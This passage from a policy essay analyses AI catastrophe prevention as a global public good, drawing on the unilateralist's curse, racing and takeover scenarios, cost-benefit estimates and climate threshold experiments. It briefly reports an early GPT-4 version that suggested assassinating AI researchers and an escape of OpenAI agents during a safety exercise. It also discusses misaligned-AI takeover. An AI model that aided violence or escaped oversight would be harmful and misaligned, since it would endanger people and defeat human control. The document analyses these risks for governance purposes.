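Some of the danger comes from honest mistakes, which become more likely as more actors gain the ability to make them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several actors who could each launch a project that affects everyone. They all want what is best for the world, and each goes ahead only if it believes the project will do good, but each estimates the effect with some error. If the project is harmful, most of them will probably hold back, but a single actor that is too optimistic can still launch it. With more actors, the most favourable estimate tends to be further from the truth.

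If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, the chance that at least one launches it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. This is the combined-risk formula with equal risks. In one of the paper's examples, the project's true value is −1 and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so rises to about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten.

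Bostrom and colleagues give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but the landowner Thomas Austin did so in 1859, thinking that a few would do little harm and might make the place feel more like home, and the rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

A country can weaken the curse by leaving the group of actors who might go ahead. In the example, the chance of a mistaken launch falls from 58% to 50% when one of five leaves. National rules can also reduce the number of independent decisions. If five countries have four AI companies each, and all 20 companies decide for themselves, the chance that at least one launches the harmful project is 97%. If each country had a regulator that decided for its four companies, and the regulators judged no better than the companies, the chance would be 58%. But if only one country had such a regulator, the chance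 would still be 95%. Bostrom and colleagues write that national laws only move the curse up to the level of nations, because the most optimistic nation is then the most likely to allow the project.

As remedies, they suggest that actors share their evidence, hold a vote, or require a higher estimated value before launching a project that many others could also launch. In one version of their model, each actor should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more when there are two actors, and at 1 or more when there are four. Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar the following February settled on safety guidelines.

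The curse has limits as an argument for restraint. Governments that read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, so an extra actor may add less danger than the formula implies. The reverse problem arises when a project needs everyone's consent, because one overly pessimistic member can block something useful, as could happen with a treaty that every country must ratify. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that people who acted alone have often done good, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. Acting alone is more worrying, though, when nobody could undo the mistake.

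Besides misjudgment, the educational programme AI Safety Fundamentals points to externalities as a reason an actor might go ahead, since a developer who cuts corners bears only a small part of the added risk. The number of capable developers can also grow fast. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Huawei researchers released a language model of comparable size, and within another six months about six developers had one, including some in South Korea and Israel. If it takes longer to learn how to build such systems safely than to learn how to build them at all, many actors may be able to cause a catastrophe before any of them knows how to avoid it.

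### A discovery helps only those who use it

Safety methods fit the best-shot rule only as far as developers adopt them. Suppose a laboratory in country A finds a method that cuts a developer's risk from 5% to 1%. If A and B both use it, the total danger falls from 9.75% to 2%. If only A does, it falls to about 6%, and most of what remains comes from B. The remaining problem is then to persuade B to use the method.

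Whether developers adopt a safety method depends a lot on what they must give up to use it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* calls this sacrifice the "safety tax", which need not be in money. If everyone agreed to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010, the world would be safe from AI catastrophe, but many developers would refuse because the safety tax is so high. A slightly worse method with almost no safety tax could prevent more harm than an excellent one that doubles the cost of training. A country that pays for safety research therefore has good reason to spend some of the money on lowering the safety tax of the resulting methods, particularly if it can't compel foreign developers to use them.

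Safety practices have spread between companies before. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, which also served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This is among the field's best examples of one contribution serving many others, although publishing a framework is much easier than following it when it becomes expensive.

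Anthropic's later conduct illustrates that difficulty. The company used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces this promise with plans for the company and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow some of those recommendations only if it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Its explanation is that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

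This claim goes further than the weakest-link rule, under which one developer's pause would do neither good nor harm. A pause would make the world less safe only if it increased the danger from others or prevented safety research that would have reduced the danger. That could happen, but Anthropic acknowledges that the situation hasn't yet arisen, and a company has a commercial interest in concluding that it shouldn't pause alone.

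A partial safety improvement can increase the danger. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "dangerous valley". Suppose a developer will release a model if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while the public would accept no more than 1%. The developer would not release a model with a 20% risk. If a new safety method lowers the risk to 5%, the developer releases it, and the public is worse off. The developer accepts too much risk because most of the harm would fall on other people. Guest and colleagues recommend licensing, so that a regulator can block such releases. A country that exports safety methods may therefore need other countries to have rules as well.

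### Could a safe leader protect everyone?

Some people think the first country to build a safe and very powerful AI system could use it to protect the whole world. That country might find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere, or build defences good enough to make them harmless. If so, prevention would be mostly a best-shot good and would depend partly on the leader's speed. A rule that slowed the leader would therefore make everyone less safe, even if no development moved abroad.

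In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a scenario of this kind, drawing on accounts by Amodei and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In their "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but set out the case for it based on national self-interest. AGI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. Racing might not reduce safety much, because researchers need powerful systems to study and can also use them as assistants. And once AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

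The argument for speed has some merit. AI Safety Fundamentals also expects the danger to fall once someone has safe and powerful AI, because societies would be more resilient and developers would have less reason to release unsafe systems. But the leader must get there first, with a system that is safe, and then be able to protect others with it. Suppose a careful leader has a 60% chance of arriving first and a 90% chance of having a safe system, while a hurried one has chances of 80% and 60%. The careful leader succeeds at both 54% of the time and the hurried leader 48%. Other numbers would favour hurrying, so the argument depends on how much hurrying reduces safety.

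Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing does great harm to safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests meant to show when a system is too dangerous to build or release, and these are of little use to a country that won't stop after a bad result.

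They also argue that alignment would address only one of five catastrophic risks, a takeover by a misaligned system. People could still use an obedient system to seize power, and a country could start a war to prevent its rival from getting one. A series of smaller disruptions might bring down the institutions that keep societies stable, or people might gradually hand over so much to AI that they lost control even though no system disobeyed. Much of the protection against these risks would have to come from laws, treaties and public debate, and a race leaves less time for them.

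Arriving first may not give the leader enough power to protect anyone. A system at capability level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. The size of the United States' lead therefore matters, and so does its ability to keep it. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated AI companies' cybersecurity at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 means withstanding the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres, and would have more reason to do so as the leader approached a decisive advantage.

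Even a large lead might not be enough if attack is easier than defence. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* explains that a defender must protect many weak points, while an attacker needs only one success. If AI shifted the balance decisively towards defence, countries would have less need to agree on pauses. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, also expects well-behaved AGIs to fail against out-of-control ones in many scenarios, partly because people wouldn't trust the well-behaved ones enough to let them do what was necessary.

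Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence, but his reasoning also undermines the case for a single protector. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he replies to a scenario in which the strongest AI turns the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030. He argues that if this is possible, the second-strongest AI could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. On this view, countries somewhat behind the leader could provide much of their own defence, and their efforts would add up.

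The dispute also depends on how rivals would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. They then lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1 to account for the added risks. Racing is still the better reply to a rival who races, because 1 is more than 0. That would change only if a joint race were worse than losing to the rival, which they suggest may be true if the race could end in human extinction. Otherwise, their case against racing depends on persuading the rival not to race, through cooperation or deterrence. This seems the weakest point of their argument, but supporters of speed have a similar problem, because a country that races to protect everyone gives its rivals a strong reason to race too.

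Barnett and Scher rate the risk from the US National Project as high for loss of control, war and a lasting bad political order, and low only for misuse. They favour a coordinated halt. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards human extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Someone who thought alignment was easier would probably rate the project as less risky, but the US would still have to avoid a war.

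### Objections to the framing

Calling AI safety a global public good suggests that countries should produce as much of it as they can and share it freely, but safety research overlaps with capability research. A system that does what its developer intends is both safer and more useful, so companies already have a strong incentive to pay for some alignment work. Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments to fund the work that reduces risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness. If a shared method made each model 30% less dangerous but led developers to release twice as many, total danger would rise by about 40%.

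Blomquist and colleagues call the overlap the "safety-capability paradox" and try to separate safety work from capability work. They think countries can share testing protocols, incident response plans, and shutdown mechanisms fairly safely. Alignment research and reliability improvements are harder to separate from progress in capabilities. This is a problem for the best-shot reading, because governments may be least willing to give a rival the discoveries that would help most. Companies can also exploit the overlap by presenting ordinary product improvements as safety work.

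An AI that is aligned with a malicious user can also help that user cause harm. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible, before training it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model did as the user asked, suggesting the assassination of leading AI researchers and naming some. OpenAI apparently never intended to release that version, but a malicious developer could keep such a system for its own use.

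The worry that nobody will take up a shared responsibility applies more to safety research than to restraint. Very few countries have companies that can train a frontier model, so the duty of restraint falls on them, and the United States or China can't reasonably pass it to a country without such companies. Responsibility for research is harder to assign. Blomquist and colleagues fear that companies will invest less in safety if everyone expects them to pay for discoveries and then give them away. They also see advantages in starting with national rules, which keep it clear who must do what. American nuclear regulation, for example, tightened after the accident at Three Mile Island and later contributed to international standards.

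Poorer countries object instead that a few powerful states may set the safety standard for everyone. Poorer countries could then lose access to useful AI, or get it later, because of dangers they did nothing to create. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to the climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth. That fear led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share responsibility for the problem but don't all have to do the same amount about it.

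Something similar would make sense for AI, since most countries have no frontier development to restrain but would need to take part in monitoring and defence. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests giving them a stake through a joint international project, which would publish its safety findings for everyone while its member states jointly owned any commercially valuable inventions or licensed them cheaply.

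## How much of the benefit one country keeps

A country that adopts a catastrophe rule bears most of its cost but receives only part of its benefit. The national share, s, is the fraction of the worldwide benefit that goes to that country. If a rule is worth B to the world and costs the country C, the world gains when B > C, but a country that cares only about its own people gains by acting alone only when sB > C.

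Suppose a rule costs country A 10 and is worth 100 to the world. If A's share of the benefit is 4%, it gets back 4 and loses 6, so it doesn't adopt the rule, even though other countries would have gained 96. If its share is 25%, it gets back 25 and adopts the rule without anybody's help. With n identical countries, each country's share is 1/n, which is why free riding gets worse in larger groups. Real countries differ in size, so the same rule can be worth its cost to one country but not to another.

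A country can also gain little from a unilateral rule even when it would keep a large share of the benefit. When countries' efforts add up, or when one country's discovery can serve everyone, A's effort produces a benefit on its own, and the only problem is that most of it goes abroad. But when safety depends on the least careful country, A's effort may produce no benefit until the others match it. In that case B is zero, and A gains nothing even if its share is 90%.

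These problems need different solutions. If most of the benefit goes abroad, other countries can offer to pay part of A's cost. If there is no benefit until other countries match A, paying A achieves nothing by itself, because A needs confidence that they will follow. Restraint in AI development is closer to a weakest-link good, but it usually does some good even when one country acts alone. For most catastrophe rules, then, B is probably above zero, and the size of the share A keeps matters.

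### A small share of a very large benefit

Even a small share can be worth a lot if the benefit is large enough. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate the benefit to Americans alone of a lower risk of nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Their method is the one American agencies use for road safety and pollution. Agencies estimate how much people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, for example by looking at how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The calculation then goes as follows:

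1. A package of preventive measures lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world's population stays below 9 billion, so a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people would kill any given American with a probability of at least 5/9. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
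4. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit is assumed to arrive only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year means dividing by 1.07¹⁰, or about 1.97, which leaves $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, so the United States would have a net gain of at least $246 billion even if no other country contributed. It would gain this much even though Americans make up less than 4% of the people protected. If every government valued a life at $7 million, the benefit to the whole world would be about $17.6 trillion. Poorer countries use lower values, so the true total is smaller and the American share of the monetary benefit is larger.

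The result changes if the measures cost more. Shulman and Thornley consider one that costs $1 trillion and also cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It isn't worth that much to the United States alone, but it could be worth it to a coalition that shares the cost. On their figures, the coalition would need about 510 million people who valued their lives as highly as Americans do. The table repeats the calculation for a country a tenth the size of the United States and for a coalition of a billion people.

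| | Country of 33 million | United States, 330 million | Coalition of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved on average | 18,150 | 181,500 | 550,000 |
| Benefit to its own people | $65 billion | $646 billion | $1.96 trillion |
| Measure costing $400 billion | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Measure costing $1 trillion | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The small country can't solve its problem by buying a tenth of the package. If a tenth of the package costs $40 billion and cuts the risk by 0.01 points, its people get only $6.5 billion of benefit. The benefit is small both because there are fewer people to protect and because they can afford less protection.

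A small place can have good reason to act if it has unusual influence over the danger. California has about 39 million people, not many more than the country in the table, but several of the leading AI companies are based there. At the same values, a rule that lowered the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth about $760 million to Californians. Nobody knows whether SB 53 lowers the risk that much, but it mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans, so a small reduction would be enough to cover its cost.

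### What could change the answer

The most contestable number is the 0.1 points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds like ours that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and give 0.5 points as their best estimate, but acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail than they provide. The package breaks even at about 0.06 points, or 1 world in 1,600. If the true figure were 0.03 points, the benefit would be $194 billion, less than half the cost, and a government could not find out by experiment which figure was right.

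The size of the cut also depends on how much risk there is. Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years: 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for each decade if the risk stays constant. A cut of 0.1 percentage points would remove about a twentieth of the risk in a decade. A reader who put the total risk at 0.05% a decade would have to reject the calculation at its first step, because the cut would be larger than the total risk.

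Ord got his figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, but note that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. The assumption that AI's risk is spread evenly over a century also looks doubtful. AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, so this decade may carry more than a tenth of the century's risk.

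Most of the other inputs lower the estimated benefit. The $7 million value for a life is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and the department's main value is $11.8 million. The 7% discount rate is the highest that federal guidance asks agencies to use. With the main value, a 3% rate and a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefit rises to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The benefit is smaller by the standards of health economics. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, it is about $412 billion, only just above the cost. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often cite, the full package would cost more than its benefit, although Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would still be worth their cost.

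Another problem is that the package contains very little about AI. The listed measures add up to about $320 billion, of which roughly $300 billion is for pandemics: vaccines, protective equipment, and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade. Nearly all of this is government spending, and none of it limits what an AI company may build.

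A limit on frontier development has costs that don't appear in any budget, such as delayed products and forgone medical research. On the same figures, a limit that cut the risk by 0.1 points would be worthwhile for the United States if it cost no more than $646 billion, or roughly 0.2% of what the American economy produces in ten years. A testing requirement might easily cost less than that, and a long pause might easily cost more. Unlike spending, a limit may also lead foreign developers to respond, so the 0.1 points must be the cut that remains after they do. If a $400 billion measure achieved a 0.1-point cut before they responded, and 38% of the avoided danger then reappeared abroad, the measure would only break even.

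### Newer estimates for AI alone

The economist Charles Jones has since tried a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large.

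If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that is about 5% of GDP a year. Spending that much would be justified only if it were very effective. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even without counting future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $300 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley's package includes at most $1 billion a year for AI.

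Percentages of GDP can hide how much of the benefit each country keeps, though. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about the same proportion of income in Portugal as in the United States, but 1% of American GDP buys roughly a hundred times as much safety research as 1% of Portugal's. Jones's result is therefore a much better argument for action by the United States, or by many countries together, than for action by Portugal alone.

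Jones has also weighed the risk of AI against its benefits, which matter more for limits on development. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a one-time risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for the benefits of AI, including economic growth of 10% a year. The acceptable risk is 33% if each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. It falls to 2% or less if extra income loses its value faster than that, because people who are already rich would then value extra years of life more than extra consumption. If AI also halved death rates, however, even these more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%, because avoiding death from disease matters as much to them as avoiding death from AI.

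Neither 2% nor 33% deserves much confidence, because the gap comes from a single assumption about how people value money. The point about cancer is harder to dismiss, since people would die if a rule delayed a cure. Some of those deaths would be abroad, because a cure that an American laboratory finds late also reaches German patients late. Other countries would therefore share the harm from American restraint as well as much of its benefit. But Jones asks whether to develop AI at all, while most catastrophe rules only require tests or a delay, so a country that waits six months would lose six months of benefits.

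### The domestic and global cost of carbon

Economists have worked out the national share in much more detail for climate change. The social cost of carbon is the harm that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world, and the domestic cost of carbon is the part of that harm that falls within one country. The Ink's *The case for climate unilateralism* gives an example. Avoiding a ton of emissions under the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 American climate law, costs Americans about $80. It prevents $200 of harm worldwide, about $40 of it in the United States. The national share is therefore about 20%, and Americans lose about $40 per ton while the world as a whole gains a net $120.

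Newer estimates suggest that the harm is far larger. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimate that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers world output by over 20%, compared with 1 to 3% in earlier work. They examined what happened to economies when the planet as a whole was unusually warm, whereas most earlier researchers had compared warm and cool years within each country. A warm planet brings more droughts, storms and extreme heat than a warm year in one country does, and therefore more economic damage.

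In a companion paper, *Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?*, Bilal and Känzig (2025) calculated how much of this harm falls on the United States and the European Union.

| Harm from one ton of carbon dioxide | World | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional method | $149 | $22 | $28 |
| Bilal and Känzig's method | $1,367 | $226 | $216 |

The American share of the harm is about 15% by the conventional method and 17% by the new one, but the total is much larger by the new one. Cutting a ton of emissions costs about $80 on average, so the United States would lose by acting alone if each ton did Americans $22 of harm, as the conventional method estimates, but gain if it did $226, as the new one does. Bilal and Känzig calculate that it would be worthwhile for the country to decarbonise 86% of its economy by 2050 without any help. Under conventional estimates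 the figure is only about 30%, most of which would pay for itself even if climate change did no harm. Smaller economies may still not gain by acting alone, since a country with a tenth of America's output would save itself only about $23 a ton even under the higher estimate.

These figures are far above most other estimates, and they are uncertain. Bilal and Känzig's latest version puts the worldwide cost at $1,207 a ton, with a 95% confidence interval from $399 to $2,015. If the American share is 17%, then at the bottom of that range cutting a ton would be worth about $68 to Americans, which is less than it would cost. The EDHEC Climate Institute thinks the method may catch worldwide shocks that conventional studies miss, but that it loses information about how damage differs between places. That loss is a particular problem for estimating the national share, which depends on where the damage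 happens.

Governments can count harm to people abroad as well as to their own citizens. The US Environmental Protection Agency's December 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon was $210 a ton for emissions in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, and it included damage worldwide. The first Trump administration had used only about $5, according to Living on Earth's *Trump Ignores Social Cost of Carbon*, partly because it left out harm abroad.

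The United States now has no official figure for the cost of greenhouse gas emissions. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (Clark, May 2025) told federal agencies that they would need to put a price on emissions in "few to none" of their decisions. Where the law requires agencies to consider emissions, they should count only effects within the United States unless the law also requires them to look abroad. If the US government judged AI rules the same way, it would ignore more than 95% of the lives a rule might save. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, it should still buy the $400 billion package.

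Clark's main reason was that the estimates are too uncertain. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* argues that this may be right about the number but is no reason to drop climate rules, since "Unquantifiable does not mean small". Governments work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without a precise estimate of what a nuclear war would cost. Similarly, a government can reasonably doubt the 0.1-point figure and still think it should require AI tests.

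### When fear of catastrophe is enough

So far the benefit of each country's effort has been a small change in a probability. Sometimes a country can see that its own failure would bring disaster on itself, and then it has no wish to free ride. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out when this happens. In their model, countries must together cut emissions by some total amount to avoid a climate catastrophe, but they don't know exactly how much is needed. If all the others do their full part, a country will do so too when

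X ≥ (c_B − b)(Q_max − Q_min).

- X is what each country loses if the catastrophe happens.
- c_B is the cost of cutting one more unit of emissions by the expensive method, which countries need once they have used up the cheap one.
- b is what a country gains from each unit through slower, gradual warming, whether or not there is a catastrophe.
- Q_min and Q_max are the smallest and largest total cuts that might turn out to be necessary. Every amount between them is equally likely.

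A country that holds back one unit saves c_B but gives up b, for a net gain of c_B − b. It also raises the chance of catastrophe by 1/(Q_max − Q_min), which raises its expected loss by X/(Q_max − Q_min). It prefers to do its part if this added loss is at least as large as the net gain, which rearranges to the condition above. The wider the range from Q_min to Q_max, the less likely one missing unit is to make a difference, so countries go back to free riding when the range is wide.

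Barrett and Dannenberg tested this with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

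With these numbers, the condition holds only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips. Holding back an expensive chip saved a student €0.95. If the number of chips needed was somewhere between 145 and 155, holding one back raised the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and the student's expected loss was €1.50. If the range was 140 to 160, it raised the chance by only five points, and the student's expected loss was €0.75, less than the saving. The group's expected loss was still €7.50, but the student bore only a tenth of it.

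| Chips needed | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, the other 6 with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

The average number of chips needed was 150 in every version, so a wider range did not make the task itself harder. Yet ten extra chips of uncertainty were enough to take a group from usually having some chance of preventing the catastrophe to having none. Even with the widest range, many students still bought all ten of the cheap chips, which did some good at little cost but could not prevent the catastrophe.

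Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success. One student can't prevent the catastrophe alone, so it is also a stable outcome for nobody to contribute. As with any weakest-link good, the members have to trust one another, and two of the ten groups failed even though they knew exactly how many chips they needed.

### Warnings that arrive halfway

If uncertainty about the danger point is the obstacle, better science might remove it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this in a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. The groups began with a very wide range for the danger point, and some received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed it. Warnings that located the danger point to within 30% had no effect, while those that located it to within 10% more than doubled the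 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Even then, many groups failed.

In a follow-up experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell gave 750 people 40 tokens each and put them in groups of five. Each player could contribute up to four tokens in each of ten rounds. If a group had contributed too little by the end, its members lost 90% of the tokens they had left. Some groups started out believing they would need between 50 and 150 tokens, then received a warning halfway through that they would need about 150, the top of that range.

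Players responded to the warning by putting in much more, but it was often too late. Half the rounds were over by then, and a group could add at most 100 more tokens. Only 28% of groups reached 150 tokens after hearing that the requirement was between 135 and 165, and 36% did after hearing that it was between 145 and 155. Among groups that faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start and got no warning, 28% reached 150. The differences were not statistically significant.

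The more precise warning did seem to help groups reach the original, easier target. All the groups that received it put in at least 100 tokens, compared with 80% of groups that had the same starting range and no warning. If 100 tokens stand for keeping warming below 2°C and 150 for keeping it below 1.5°C, a precise warning might help the world meet the first target but not the second. Hurlstone and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether the sacrifices in the game match those real countries would have to make.

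The follow-up also qualifies Barrett and Dannenberg's result. All groups succeeded when they knew from the start that they needed exactly 100 tokens, half of what they had, but only 64% did when they knew they needed exactly 150. So knowing exactly how much is needed to avoid a danger may not be enough if that amount is very large.

### The unknown danger point in AI

No one knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a sharp danger point. The escape of OpenAI's agents during a safety exercise was a warning of a kind, but it didn't show how far off a much worse incident might be. These experiments suggest that countries are unlikely to hold back out of fear alone while the uncertainty is this wide. A government that wants restraint abroad therefore has good reason to pay for tests that reduce that uncertainty and to share the results.

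The size of the catastrophe may partly make up for the uncertainty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's condition, a larger loss, X, allows a wider range for the number of chips needed. If the students had stood to lose €95 instead of €15, the condition would have held even when that number was anywhere between 100 and 200. Since an AI catastrophe might kill most of a country's people, X could be enormous. But the saving from not holding back could also be enormous if a government believes the leading country in AI will dominate the others.

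The comparison with climate change is also weak because a single AI developer could cross the danger point on its own, whatever the others did. In the game, the players' chips were added together, so nine careful players could make up for a careless one. Other developers' restraint is therefore less reliable as protection, but each developer has a stronger reason to restrain itself, because it can't assume that its own step will make no difference.

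Suppose a country gains 2 from each further step in capability and would lose 100 in a catastrophe. If the danger point is equally likely to be at any of the next 20 steps, the first step carries a 5% risk and an expected loss of 5, so the country stops. If it is equally likely to be at any of the next 100 steps, the first step has an expected loss of only 1, so the country goes ahead. Each safe step leaves fewer places for the danger point to be, which raises the risk of the next step, but the country has no reason to stop until 50 steps remain. By then it has run a 50% risk of catastrophe. The country would run this risk even with no rival to race against, and the calculation leaves out harm to other countries.

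Late warnings might be less of a problem for AI than for the climate. Replacing the world's power stations takes decades, but a company can stop a training run the same day. Stopping quickly helps only if the warning comes before the dangerous model leaves the developer's control, since nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that make it work) are public.

Governments could also agree on a danger point instead of waiting to discover one. Scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed red lines of this kind in Beijing in March 2024. Governments can easily know exactly where an agreed line is, but crossing it doesn't automatically hurt the country that does so, whereas the players in the experiments lost their money whenever the group fell short. A government that crossed a red line and came to no harm might conclude that the line had been too cautious, so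 other countries would have to penalize it. Barrett and Dannenberg reach the same conclusion about the climate when uncertainty is large, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol.

The players also believed what the experimenters told them about the range. Governments may not believe the same scientists, or may not want to. Even after decades of research, Clark's list of uncertainties about carbon began with whether greenhouse gas emissions are changing the climate at all. If the American and Chinese governments disagreed about how close the danger point in AI was, the less worried one would see no reason to stop, however precise the other's evidence was.

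## The leakage objection, premise by premise

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies asked for slower development, and officials in Washington objected that China would not slow down too and that the United States couldn't spare the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on their pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

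### Who makes the objection

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). Days earlier, he had warned that China would "overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", that the country was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

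In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). In September he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council on science and technology, warned that overregulation could erase the United States' lead of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

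Even Amodei accepts part of the leakage objection. In his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, extends the argument to rules that America's allies impose on American companies. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* reports that Meta's engineers spent 590,000 hours, a year's work for 355 people, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law. American companies have also paid 83% of all fines under the EU's privacy law, though they account for only 10% of the EU's imports of information and communications services. ITIF concludes that such rules weaken Western companies and leave room for Chinese ones.

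This is weak evidence about catastrophe rules, since none of these laws is designed to prevent catastrophes. ITIF also mentions that China's share of the global language model market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025. But R1 was cheap and capable, which is enough to explain the rise without European regulation.

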